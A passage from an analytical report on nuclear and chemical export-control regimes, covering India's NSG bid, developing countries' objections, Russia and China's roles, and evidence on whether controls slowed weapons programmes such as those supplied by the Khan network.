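President Barack Obama backed Indian membership of the NSG in 2010. According to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, a bloc led by China opposed India's entry at the Seoul plenary in June 2016. Members met again in Vienna that November to discuss criteria, and China asked for a "non-discriminatory" solution for all applicants outside the NPT. India's bid failed again in 2017. In January 2019 China said India would have to sign the NPT first.

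India's case rests on the wording of the factors. Das (2021), in *An Evaluation of Multilateral Export Control Regimes Against Weapons of Mass Destruction*, cites two Indian analysts who find that India meets four of the five, and adds that the American government did not regard the treaty factor as mandatory. France also set a precedent by helping to found the NSG while refusing to join the NPT. The precedent is imperfect because France counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and could therefore join the treaty in 1992 without disarming.

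Opponents regard the treaty factor as different in kind from the others. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* calls it a "core criterion". As a member, India would help enforce full-scope safeguards without having accepted them. The five nuclear-weapon states in the group haven't accepted them either, but they have taken on the NPT's other obligations.

China has asked for a single rule for all countries outside the NPT, which could let in India and Pakistan together, and also for a requirement to sign the treaty, which would keep both out. The case for a single rule is better, because admitting India by a special decision would repeat the exception members made for it in 2008, and India could then veto Pakistan's entry for good. The demand that applicants sign the treaty is hard to take at face value, because China sold the later Chashma reactors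 to Pakistan, which has not signed it.

Treaty membership could explain why India's two applications had different outcomes, but so could China's position, since China belongs to the NSG and not to the Australia Group. India's admission to two other regimes helps to separate these explanations. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 and the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, and China is in neither. Wassenaar's members admitted India even though their criteria also mention adherence to the NPT, which suggests that China's opposition has mattered more than treaty membership. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the NPT is less important to a group concerned with conventional arms, and China was not the only objector at Seoul. But the critics of the 2008 exemption gave way under American pressure, and the smaller objectors might well do so again if China dropped its opposition.

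India was still seeking entry in 2026. In June, India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach* reported that Slovakia had repeated its support in a joint statement during a visit by the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. In July, Australia agreed to sell India uranium (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). The exemption permits such sales, so India can have most of the trade without joining. Membership would mainly bring it status and a say over the rules, including those on enrichment plants that India wants to reverse.

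### The charge that the groups are illegitimate

India wants to join the NSG, but many developing countries object to the existence of such groups. They have made the complaint for decades, particularly through the Non-Aligned Movement. It can be set out as an argument:

1. The weapons treaties promise their parties access to peaceful technology.
2. A self-selected club of suppliers restricts that access.
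3. The countries affected had no say in the club's rules.
4. The restriction is therefore unjust.

The first premise is partly true. SIPRI notes in a December 2024 backgrounder that the NPT and the chemical and biological conventions all recognise a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. But none of them obliges any party to transfer technology, and all set requirements that an importer must meet first. A country can fairly claim a right to take part in peaceful trade, but not a right to any particular reactor or fermenter.

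The groups accept that they choose their own members but deny that they restrict much trade. The NSG's members say in the IAEA text that few NPT parties have been refused a listed item, and then only when the supplier had good reason to suspect proliferation. The Australia Group's secretariat says in the WTO chapter that its controls have "only a minimal impact" on total trade. These are the groups' own assessments, and neither group publishes its members' refusals by destination. The European Commission's low figure for blocked exports gives these assessments some support.

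Totals can hide serious harm, though. A refused fermenter hardly registers in world trade, but it could hold up a country's only vaccine plant.

At the UN, some states have gone further and argued that there is no evidence that export controls measurably affect development. They cite studies in which countries that adopt export controls also trade more in high technology, but this is weak support because countries with advanced industries have more reason to adopt controls. More usefully, SIPRI concludes from recent research that supplier restrictions are one of many obstacles to technology transfer, and that sanctions often matter more than export controls. Some of the resentment toward the groups may therefore concern American and European sanctions that the groups did not write.

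The third premise is mostly true, and the NSG's direct reply to it is poor. Its members say they "understand the reasons for these concerns" and insist that their aims have always been non-proliferation and peaceful cooperation, but good aims do not give outsiders a say. The IAEA text contains two better replies. First, most NSG members import much of their own nuclear equipment and fuel and must give suppliers the same assurances as anyone else, so they are bound by the rules they make. Second, the most important rule in the guidelines makes full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, and the parties to the NPT, including the buyers, endorsed it in 1995, three years after the NSG adopted it.

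Neither reply covers the control lists. Briefings on the lists help outside governments apply the rules but don't let them change the rules. The Australia Group has claimed to be in touch with around 50 non-members a year, and the NSG held an event for African governments alongside its 2025 plenary. Brockmann found no reports of the Australia Group's regional dialogues since 2022. The group has instead invited selected countries to sessions at its own meetings. According to *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan told the plenary in June 2026 about its outreach in the Philippines.

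Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow from them alone. Every supplier has treaty duties not to help weapons programmes and is free to turn down a doubtful sale. An agreement among suppliers about when to refuse isn't unjust just because the buyer had no part in it. Coordination does mean that a buyer refused by one member may be refused by the others as well. That is the purpose of the groups, but it makes a mistaken refusal more harmful, and the buyer cannot appeal to the group because the group makes no licensing decisions.

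The critics' complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, at least against the NSG. The NSG's slides for the 2026 NPT conference list a "common, non-discriminatory standard" among its goals. Yet the 2008 exemption spared India the full-scope safeguards that NPT members without nuclear weapons have to accept. A country that gave up the option of nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology can reasonably ask what it gained. The Australia Group has made no comparable exception.

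### Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Non-aligned countries made the complaint in more legal terms during negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they wanted to replace the Australia Group. Article XI bars parties from restricting peaceful trade in chemicals with one another in ways that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. According to Brockmann, non-aligned states argued that this would make barriers to the chemical trade inadmissible. On that view, a country that had accepted the convention's inspections had shown its good faith, and other parties should not subject its purchases to export licensing.

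Australia Group members replied that their controls served the convention's purpose. In its chapter in the WTO volume, the secretariat interprets Article XI as recognising that legitimate trade cannot develop freely until illicit trade is gone, and therefore considers measures taken solely to carry out the convention valid.

The dispute depends on which export restrictions are incompatible with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Australia Group members have the stronger argument on licensing itself, because the convention's duty to keep toxic chemicals out of weapons covers more than the chemicals on its schedules, and a government can hardly meet that duty without asking who is buying. Their position would be much weaker if they refused sales for commercial or political reasons. The group's guidelines rule out impeding trade that could not contribute to weapons or terrorism, but outsiders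 cannot check whether individual refusals comply.

A similar quarrel followed when the Australia Group extended its controls to biological agents in 1991. The group became a major point of contention in negotiations on a protocol to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Relations improved in the early 2000s, but parties to the convention still argue about export controls when they discuss Article X, its provision on peaceful cooperation.

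### The "peaceful uses" resolutions

China has since taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted its resolutions on "promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security" in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Votes in favour rose from 78 to 94 and then to 105. Between the second and third votes, fifteen states switched to yes, two of them from no, and four stopped voting in favour. In committee in 2024, states also voted separately on one paragraph and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly (2024).

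All three texts express concern that export controls are creating "undue" restrictions on peaceful trade. The 2024 version is harsher about the suppliers, describing the restrictions as increasing and including among them "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". It is milder on membership. The 2022 resolution called for the supplier groups to be "open to participation by all states", which would have given every buyer a veto under a consensus rule. The 2024 text calls only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", a change that may have made it easier for countries such as Brazil to vote yes.

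Western governments see the resolutions as a response to American controls on exports of advanced chips and other technology to China. Those controls probably explain why China began the campaign, but SIPRI attributes the wider support behind the 105 votes to developing countries' long-standing grievances about national export controls, sanctions and unkept treaty promises, as well as about the groups.

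Members of the two groups also voted differently. All 42 Australia Group countries voted against or abstained each time. Argentina moved from abstention to a no in 2024, and India abstained throughout. In the NSG, China, Russia, Kazakhstan and South Africa voted in favour all three times, and Belarus co-sponsored the 2024 text. Brazil switched from abstention to a yes in 2024, as its term as NSG chair was ending. At least six of the seven countries that belong only to the NSG have therefore backed a text critical of supplier groups. One of them, Kazakhstan, is the Australia Group's sole adherent and has promised to follow that group's rules, although the texts it voted for criticise such rules.

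The General Assembly passed a fourth resolution in late 2026. Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026), a Chinese news report dated 4 December, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who linked the resolution to artificial intelligence and a widening technological gap between rich and poor countries. He said it had passed with a large vote but gave no figures.

SIPRI found in 2024 that the General Assembly resolutions had disrupted the groups' work little, if at all, and far less than Russia's invasion of Ukraine had. It worries about the countries that have adopted the groups' lists voluntarily, many of which voted for the resolutions or abstained. The resolutions don't oblige these countries to change their laws, but if the countries stopped updating their lists or refused training, the groups would lose coverage that they could not easily replace by admitting new members.

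## Russia and China inside the nuclear group and outside the Australia Group

Russia and China can each veto decisions in the NSG but have no say in the Australia Group. Because both belong to the NSG, it includes almost every important nuclear exporter, but its members quarrel more than the Australia Group's do. China, the world's largest chemical producer, has never agreed to the Australia Group's rules.

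### How Moscow came to join only one group

The Soviet Union had its own reasons to worry about nuclear exports before India's test. It began helping China's nuclear programme in 1955, refused to hand over weapon designs in 1959 and ended the cooperation in 1961. China tested a bomb anyway in 1964. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* argues that this history made Moscow take India's misuse of Canadian and American goods seriously.

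The same article quotes a recollection that Washington and Moscow had agreed not to bring their rivalry into the group. The two governments shared intelligence about South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. They also worked together after learning that a West German exporter was sending Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan under false declarations. Moscow then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who had been exporting heavy water in lots just below 1,000 kilograms, the threshold for trigger-list controls. Much of this happened in the 1980s, when the full NSG was not meeting, so the cooperation probably came more from a shared aim than from the group.

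The Australia Group's first members were Western countries that already controlled chemical exports and saw the Soviet Union as part of the chemical weapons problem. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) reports that in December 1989 the Soviet Union declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, compared with 29,000 for the United States. In March 1991, the United States began requiring licenses to export chemical manufacturing equipment to 28 destinations, including the Soviet Union and China.

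Western governments also feared that Eastern European countries short of hard currency would sell chemical weapons ingredients and equipment. In mid-1990 an American team visited Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia to press for better export laws. That December, Britain hosted a conference in London where Australia Group members discussed controls with the Soviet Union and its former allies. Hungary and Poland had the most advanced legislation.

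Several of those countries soon became members. Hungary first attended in June 1993, at the meeting that adopted the group's no-undercut rule, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia followed in 1994. Ukraine and the three Baltic states, all once part of the Soviet Union, joined in the following decade. Russia did not, although the Indian think tank IDSA (2008) noted that it had joined all the other supplier groups.

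Russia wanted to join the Australia Group. A leaked American cable on the group's April 2008 plenary, published as Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), records a discussion of Russia's "continued interest in membership". Members were concerned by how Russia carried out its export controls and by its lack of openness about its chemical and biological weapons activities. They discussed sending experts to look at the export-control system, which might have settled the first concern but not the second. The group's criteria require an applicant to be in good standing under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia was still not a member in 2026.

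### China's applications

China applied to all four supplier groups in the 2000s, and only the NSG admitted it. The NSG's members approved China's application in May 2004, along with those of Estonia, Lithuania and Malta. The four became full members on 10 June, after exchanging letters reaffirming that they would follow the rules, the Arms Control Association reported.

China signed a deal to supply Pakistan with a second reactor at Chashma on 4 May, just over five weeks before it joined the group. The deal therefore fell under the exemption for contracts that predate membership. The South China Morning Post's *Great wall against nuclear weapons* lists the reactor among the objections to China's membership. Critics also pointed out that Chinese companies had continued to transfer sensitive nuclear technology after China joined the NPT in 1992.

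The Bush administration backed the application nonetheless, as part of a wider policy of bringing China into international institutions. Lucas, in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the decision because all five nuclear-weapon states could now coordinate their export controls with the other members. The argument was good on coverage, but it depended on China interpreting the rules as the other members did.

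The missile group turned China down later the same year. The United States had just accused Chinese companies of proliferation and imposed sanctions on them, and Beijing called the sanctions "wrong practices", according to the Arms Control Association. China's application to the Australia Group also stalled. SIPRI attributes the failed applications to members' concerns about China's "proliferation patterns" and says China then lost interest.

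American doubts about China's chemical exports predated the application. In April 1991 a senior State Department official told Congress that he was concerned about how China controlled exports of precursors. A month earlier, the director of American naval intelligence had listed China among 14 countries that probably had chemical weapons. GAO reports that India and South Korea were on the same list. Both have since joined the Australia Group after satisfying its existing members, so early suspicion did not permanently rule a country out.

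### How much of each market the groups cover

The two groups have similar memberships, with 41 countries in common, but differ greatly in what their members can sell. The figures below are rough approximations for the early 2020s, from general knowledge rather than a published dataset, and indicate only the scale of each market.

| Market | Russia | China | Inside the relevant group |
|---|---|---|---|
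| Uranium enrichment capacity | Just over 40% | About 15% | Nearly all (NSG) |
| Power reactors under construction abroad | More than all other exporters combined | Pakistan only | All exporters (NSG) |
| Chemical sales by value | A few per cent at most | Over 40% | Under 60% (Australia Group) |

Without Russia and China, the NSG's members would have only about two-fifths of the world's enrichment capacity and would lack the most active reactor exporter. The balance among reactor suppliers had already shifted toward the two countries by 2017, when *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* described their state companies pursuing agreements with scores of countries while reactor builders in North America, Europe and Japan were in financial crisis.

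The Australia Group's actual share of chemical sales must be well below 60%, because Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan are outside it, as are China and Russia. According to the group, Albania and Montenegro declared in 2025 that they would follow its guidelines, joining Kazakhstan, previously the only adherent. None of the three has a large chemical industry by world standards, so the new adherents add little to the group's share.

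But total sales are a crude measure of coverage. Most of the chemical industry's revenue comes from plastics, fertilisers and other products that no supplier group controls, and China's share of sales of the 91 listed precursors could be higher or lower than its share of total sales. Australia Group members may make most of the best glass-lined reaction vessels or peptide synthesisers even if they make a minority of the world's bulk chemicals. Enrichment capacity is also an imperfect measure, since selling enriched fuel for a power station is much less dangerous than selling the centrifuges. But a country that enriches on a commercial scale usually has centrifuge technology it could sell, so the figures cover most of the suppliers that matter.

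### When an outsider sells anyway

The earlier two-supplier game shows why coverage matters. The order is worth 10, the sellers split it equally, and proliferation costs each member 8. Suppose that an outsider, C, makes an equally good product and will sell it whatever the members do. A member that refuses ends at −8, because the harm comes anyway. A member that sells alongside C gets half the order and ends at −3. With two members, A and B, the payoffs are:

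| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | −8, −8 | −8, −3 |
| **A sells** | −3, −8 | −4.7, −4.7 |

As in the original game, A does better by selling regardless of what B does. But A and B now also do better if both sell than if both refuse, so they no longer have a shared interest in restraint for a supplier group to protect. A no-undercut rule could still hold them back, but the penalty for undercutting would have to exceed 5 instead of 2, and members would be punishing each other to enforce a refusal that stopped nothing.

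In 1974 France was a nuclear supplier outside the Zangger Committee, as documents at the National Security Archive show, and Kissinger responded by bringing it into a new group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Including France required weaker rules, but France accepted them.

The game is too pessimistic if the outsider's product is worse. Suppose the buyer prefers the members' plant and turns to C only if both refuse, and that C's plant causes harm of 2 instead of 8. If A and B both refuse, each ends at −2. If both sell, they split the order and each ends at −3. Refusing together is therefore worthwhile again, as long as C's plant does less than three-eighths of the harm that the members' plant would. But each member is still tempted to sell alone, and deterring that would take a penalty of more than 4.

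Foreign availability therefore depends on quality, price and delay as well as on whether anyone outside the regime sells the item. A licensing officer who finds a Chinese listing for a corrosion-resistant valve would also need to know whether the valve would survive in a nerve-agent plant and how soon the buyer could get enough of them before concluding that a refusal is pointless.

An outsider may also have controls of its own. Suppose C's product is just as good, but C sometimes refuses doubtful buyers. If A and B both refuse, each loses 8 when C sells. If they both sell, each loses 3 when C refuses and about 4.7 when C sells. A and B therefore do better by refusing together if the chance that C refuses is above about 53%, so an outsider can be less strict than the members and still make their restraint worthwhile.

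Small orders also make it easier for a member to refuse a sale that an outsider is certain to make. The harm is the same whatever the member does, so refusing costs it only its share of the revenue. That could be billions of dollars for a reactor, but it is trivial for a few drums of a precursor, and a government may gladly give it up to avoid having its own companies' labels turn up in a chemical weapons plant. This helps to explain why Australia Group members keep controlling common chemicals that a buyer could get in China.

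### What Russia and China control on their own

Both countries require licenses for some exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* says their national controls cover some, but not all, of the items on the group's lists.

In December 1994 the President of the Russian Federation (1994) approved a list of chemicals, equipment and technologies that have peaceful uses but could help create chemical weapons, and required licences to export them. A decree of August 2001 replaced that order. The current chemical list dates from July 2022, according to Brace Law Firm's *Export Control in Russia*. The United Nations' record of how Russia carries out Resolution 1540 also lists agreements with other former Soviet states to coordinate controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction. Russia has therefore had the necessary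 legal framework for three decades, and the concern members raised in 2008 was about how Russia used it.

China's controls omit some Australia Group items, yet SIPRI finds that their overall scope now goes "far beyond" what the four supplier groups have agreed. Since 2023 China has added critical minerals and the technologies for processing them. It has used these controls against the United States in response to chip restrictions and tariffs, against Japan as punishment for remarks about Taiwan, and against European companies. A government with the staff and legal powers to do this could also license exports of every precursor on the Australia Group's list, so the remaining gaps more likely reflect policy than a lack of capacity.

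The Chemical Weapons Convention narrows the gap a little, because Russia and China are both parties and must apply its trade rules to the chemicals on its schedules, which include 40 of the Australia Group's 91 precursors. But the strictest rules apply to sales to the very few countries outside the convention. The convention does not require China to license the sale of a Schedule 3 chemical to a trading company in a member state, the kind of sale a front company would try to arrange.

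The comparison would be more useful if it covered enforcement. A country could copy all five Australia Group lists and still approve every application, while another with a shorter list might check each buyer carefully. The important factor in the outsider game is how often the outsider refuses a dangerous sale, and a control list's text is weak evidence of that.

### The case for having rivals inside

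The best argument for including Russia and China in the NSG is coverage. Few countries can export a reactor or an enrichment plant, so leaving out either Russia or China would give buyers a serious alternative supplier that had not agreed to the group's conditions.

Membership also seems to affect what a government writes into its own law. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, a Russian delegate told the NPT's 2026 review conference that Russia had based its nuclear export controls on the rules and lists of the NSG and the Zangger Committee, and that it put their decisions into its regulations "in a timely manner and without delay". But Russia covers only part of the Australia Group's lists. It therefore follows the lists it helped to write more closely than the others, even though the same government and customs service handle both. This evidence is suggestive, but the claim about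 nuclear controls is Russia's own, and a country with a large nuclear export business has other reasons to keep its rules acceptable to customers.

Kondratenkov praised the NSG in a speech in which he also condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, blamed Washington for the failure of the nuclear test-ban treaty to enter into force, and criticised the plan to supply Australia with nuclear submarines. He held up the group as proof that suppliers could agree on export controls "on a non-discriminatory basis". That phrase is hard to reconcile with the exemption for India, which Russia had helped to push through. But a government planning to leave the group or openly ignore it would have had little reason to defend it before an audience that includes many of the group's critics.

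China has been similarly positive. According to SIPRI, its white paper on arms control, published at the end of 2025, highlights its active part in the NSG and its contacts with the other groups. But China has also sponsored UN resolutions that criticise supplier groups. It may see no contradiction, since it objects mainly to restrictions it had no part in making.

Members can also use a supplier group to complain to each other. When China later supplied more reactors at Chashma, for example, other members could cite its 2004 declaration of existing projects against it. They failed to stop the sale, as they had failed to stop Russia's first shipment of fuel to Tarapur. But if China had stayed outside the group, it would not have had to reconcile the sale with a declaration or the group's rules. This kind of pressure depends on members being willing to complain. The United States made most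 of the complaints in both cases, and SIPRI reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement and sharply reduced staff contacts with foreign governments on export controls.

### The case for keeping them out

A rival that joins a group gains a veto and may use it for purposes unrelated to the group's work. Russia has obstructed new controls since 2022. China used its position in the NSG to bargain over the Missile Technology Control Regime. By 2015 it was saying that it would not support India's entry to the NSG while the United States opposed China's own admission to the missile group, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Keeping China out of the missile group thus created an obstacle in the nuclear one. This supports consistent membership across groups as much as it supports exclusion, because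 a government that belongs to one group but not another can use the first to press for entry to the second.

Members also share less information when they do not trust all the other members. In March 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, warned that enlarging the NSG would give the Soviet Union "direct access to Western suppliers' relations with Western consumers". A year later British officials hesitated to tell Moscow about Pakistan's purchases of inverters. Rivals can share secrets about a country that neither of them protects, as the Americans and Soviets did over South Africa, but this is much harder when the suspect is a friend of one of them.

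The Australia Group would find it harder still, because Russia itself is one of the suspects. Members use the group's Information Exchange to discuss particular countries and how they buy what they need. In both 2025 and 2026 they discussed concerns about chemical and biological proliferation by Russia, Iran and North Korea, which they could hardly do with a Russian delegation present.

Ukraine has belonged to the Australia Group since 2005. International inspectors have confirmed in three reports that riot control agents were used as a weapon on the battlefield there, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. In its 2025 statement, the Australia Group deplored this use against one of its members and expressed grave concern about the alleged use of chloropicrin. In its 2026 statement, the group called on Russia by name to comply with both weapons conventions and expressed concern about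 Russia's alleged role in the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. If Russia had been a member, it could have tried to block the group's call for strict controls on chloropicrin exports.

Members of a group can also make exceptions for their clients, as Russia did for India and China did for Pakistan. But both might well have made the same sales as non-members, without having to justify them. These cases show that a rival can't be trusted to keep every rule, but they are weaker evidence that the rule would have worked better if the rival had been left out.

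### Reviewing China's application

SIPRI suggested in June 2026 that the groups could review China's pending applications, including the one to the Australia Group. It hoped that small steps towards including China might encourage the country to pull back from national controls that go beyond the international lists. SIPRI acknowledged that this would be "highly challenging" and that China might keep using export controls as a weapon whatever the others did.

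The argument is less convincing for minerals than for chemicals. By SIPRI's own account, China expanded its mineral controls in response to American restrictions and tariffs, which Australia Group membership would not remove. China's large share of world chemical production is a better reason to reconsider its application. If China applied the full lists and checked its buyers, Australia Group members could be more confident that their own export refusals had an effect.

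Unlike China, Russia makes only a small share of the world's chemicals, so its absence reduces the Australia Group's coverage only slightly. Members also accuse Russia of a pattern of chemical attacks, which makes it hard to see how they could find it in good standing under the conventions. China is not among the countries named as proliferation concerns in the 2025 and 2026 statements, although those lists are not exhaustive. Both countries are missing from the group, but their admission should be considered separately.

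Even so, China would need the consent of all 42 member countries to join the Australia Group. They include Japan, a target of China's recent export controls, and India, whose entry to the NSG China has blocked for a decade. India could retaliate by blocking China's entry. Once admitted, China could also veto every later change to the control lists. The group has updated its lists more reliably than any other because its members mostly agree.

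Adherence would avoid the veto problem, since China would follow the guidelines and lists without having a vote. The group would gain much of the coverage, but China would not promise to consult before approving an export that a member had refused. Members would have some contacts to build on, since Brockmann records that the group held outreach talks with China in 2012–13. But China complains of rules made without it, and may not want to sign up to more of them. Members could make the offer more attractive by inviting Chinese specialists to technical discussions of new equipment. Members would also learn something about China's industry from these discussions, without revealing their intelligence about buyers.

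## Evidence on whether the controls slowed weapons programmes

Arguments about who should belong to a supplier group matter only if its controls hinder weapons programmes. There is good evidence that controls pushed some buyers for nuclear weapons programmes into slower and riskier ways of getting equipment, but much weaker evidence that they kept any country from getting the bomb. Too little is public about purchases for chemical and biological weapons programmes to say with confidence whether controls had either effect.

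### Why prevention is hard to measure

Export controls leave little evidence when they work, because refused buyers rarely admit what they wanted the goods for, and buyers who expect a refusal may never place an order. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, points out that successes are often routine decisions by mid-level officials, while failures are widely reported.

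Studying only the weapons programmes that went ahead can be very misleading about the effect of export controls. Suppose ten governments consider a programme and controls deter six of them. Of the four that go ahead, three get the bomb. Someone who studied only those four would conclude that controls fail three times out of four. But if the other six had lost interest for their own reasons, the controls would have deterred none of them, and the record of actual programmes would be the same.

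Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions have mostly failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred governments that depended on the United States from starting one. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, only governments with little to lose from American sanctions have started programmes, so sanctions look ineffective in the cases where they are imposed. Export controls may also have deterred some governments from starting programmes, but this effect is hard to separate from that of sanctions because the threat of sanctions became credible in the same years that the NSG published its guidelines.

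Weapons programmes also faced pressures other than export controls. The United States pressed West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up nuclear weapons work. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and saboteurs damaged Iranian centrifuges. Most countries joined the NPT, although CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* acknowledges that researchers still have work to do on how and why the treaty restrains its members. Each of these could help explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons, so the low total cannot show how much export controls contributed.

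The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, written when the group had 30 member countries, acknowledges that the effectiveness of its measures "cannot be established in an absolute manner". It claims, however, that they "clearly" raised the cost of a chemical weapons programme by cutting off some sources of supply and diverting delivery routes. On prevention, it says only that costs "may" have risen in some cases until a government lost interest. It names no country as an example of either effect.

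### What a delay is worth

The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch focuses on delay rather than outright prevention. Her *Frustration and Delay* (2019) examines the secondary effects of supply-side controls, and in a 2018 essay she argued that controlling nuclear exports had slowed proliferation. Her later book, *Nuclear Decisions* (2023), treats a weapons programme as a series of choices to speed up or turn back, which leaders make as money runs short or threats change.

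On this view a delay can turn into prevention. Suppose a programme has a one-in-ten chance each year of ending for an unrelated reason, such as a coup, a diplomatic deal or a budget crisis. If it needs seven years to produce a bomb, it has a 48% chance of getting there. If refusals stretch that to twelve years, the chance falls to 28%. Historians would credit the coup or the deal, because the refusals would not have stopped the programme directly. The benefit depends on that yearly chance. If a government's leaders never waver, the refusals only delay its bomb by five years.

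Every dedicated nuclear weapons project that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Later projects have taken longer and failed more often, even though the technology was older and better known. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been easier.

The slowdown in nuclear weapons projects doesn't match the dates of the controls very well. The NSG published its first guidelines in 1978 and did not cover dual-use goods until 1992, so projects from the 1970s and 1980s ran for years while many useful goods were easy to buy. The faster early projects also included those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had far more engineers and factories than Libya or Iraq. Poor management could also account for much of the later slowness. Export controls are probably part of the explanation, but the pattern doesn't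 show how large a part.

France held up Pakistan's plutonium route to a bomb by cancelling Pakistan's reprocessing plant, and Pakistan had no plutonium-producing reactor of its own running until 1998, about twenty years later. By then it had long been producing highly enriched uranium with centrifuges, using designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts that Pakistani agents had bought in Europe. The cancellation therefore delayed Pakistan's plutonium by decades but its first bomb by much less, and perhaps not at all.

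### Kemp's case that controls no longer work

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) challenges supply-side controls, drawing on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. He concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could restrict. According to MIT News, he found that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

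Kemp also argues that a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect, which makes his first point more serious. Much of the value of a licensing system comes from what officials learn from orders, and they learn nothing this way about a country that buys nothing sensitive abroad. Kemp therefore wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons countries want nuclear weapons, and to rely less on denying them the means.

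Kemp's history is better evidence of what is technically possible than of what governments do. A Carnegie Endowment (2010) discussion with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both just published books on nuclear supply, started from the premise that countries seeking the bomb rarely develop programmes without help from other states, companies or smuggling networks. Iran, Libya and North Korea all went to A. Q. Khan. If Kemp is right that they did not strictly need him, they either did not know it or thought that buying would be quicker.

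Some of the twenty countries, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, were also industrially advanced. Kemp uses the government studies to argue that the skills required were modest, but a small team that gets one machine to spin still has to make thousands that run reliably for years. Bad materials and poor workmanship can cause long delays at that stage. Kemp thinks controls can still help in cases such as Libya and Iraq, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his article.

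Koch and Kemp disagree less than their titles suggest. Export controls can slow a government that tries to import what its weapons programme needs, as most recent ones have, but do little about a government that patiently builds its own. The worry is that governments refused imports will learn to make the equipment themselves. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges after years of buying abroad, but it is hard to show that refusals caused the change.

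### The Khan network

Khan first bought nuclear equipment for Pakistan and later sold the same kinds of goods to others. His largest known order was for a complete enrichment plant for Libya. Middlemen split the order among workshops in different countries that each made or assembled part of it, often from goods that were not on any control list. Trading companies in Dubai then shipped the parts onward under harmless descriptions. Malaysian police, South African prosecutors and the IAEA later traced most of the supply chain.

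| Country | Part in the Libyan order | NSG member in 2003? |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and some equipment | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Trading companies and trans-shipment | No |
| Malaysia | Workshop making components | No |
| Turkey | Workshops assembling electrical equipment | Yes |
| South Africa | Workshop building plant equipment | Yes |
| Switzerland and Germany | Engineers and middlemen | Yes |

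The Malaysian company said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no general law on dual-use exports under which officials might have questioned this. In October 2003 the American and British governments had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy while it was carrying Malaysian-made components from Dubai to Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December. Two men involved in the work in South Africa later pleaded guilty there and received suspended sentences.

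Three of the seven countries in the table were outside the NSG, so its rules did not cover them. The other four had promised to follow the rules but did not stop what was happening on their territory. Blackford lists South Africa and Malaysia among the countries that did not adequately implement export controls. He also says that weak enforcement and the lack of checks on how buyers use dual-use goods are among the system's main problems.

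Yet Blackford thinks Khan's network is partly a sign that the controls worked. Iran and Libya belonged to the NPT, and without export controls they might have bought the equipment from established suppliers instead of turning to Khan. Relying on him slowed them down. Iran received its first centrifuge designs in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a working cascade, a linked series of centrifuges, until 2006. Libya gave up its programme with much of the equipment still in boxes.

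This is the best case-study evidence for delay, but Libya had few trained engineers and might have struggled with equipment from any source. Blackford himself also thinks that Iran and Libya went to Khan largely to hide their plants from inspectors. A government with that aim would have avoided an open purchase even if a supplier had offered one, so safeguards account for some of the delay.

The NSG responded with its 2004 catch-all clause and, a year later, by making a buyer's own export controls a criterion for nuclear sales. The catch-all clause let members stop a Swiss or German middleman from ordering unlisted parts, but neither measure covered a workshop in Malaysia. Resolution 1540 did require Malaysia to have controls, but it passed its law only in 2010. It did so mainly because the United States and others offered benefits and its own leadership changed. Blackford wanted to go further,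 with dual-use exports reported to the IAEA and eventually a treaty on nuclear exports. Governments have not adopted the treaty. CNAS's *7 Things America Can Do to Counter International Nuclear Threats* (2019) called the effort to close the gaps that Khan had exploited "woefully lagging".

Governments also run such networks themselves. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016) concludes that illicit buying by the state played a crucial role in advancing the Iranian and North Korean programmes. McGoldrick describes how Iran used dummy companies and false end-use statements. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, so the controls did not prevent that bomb, though they may have made it more expensive.

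### Syria's chemical purchases

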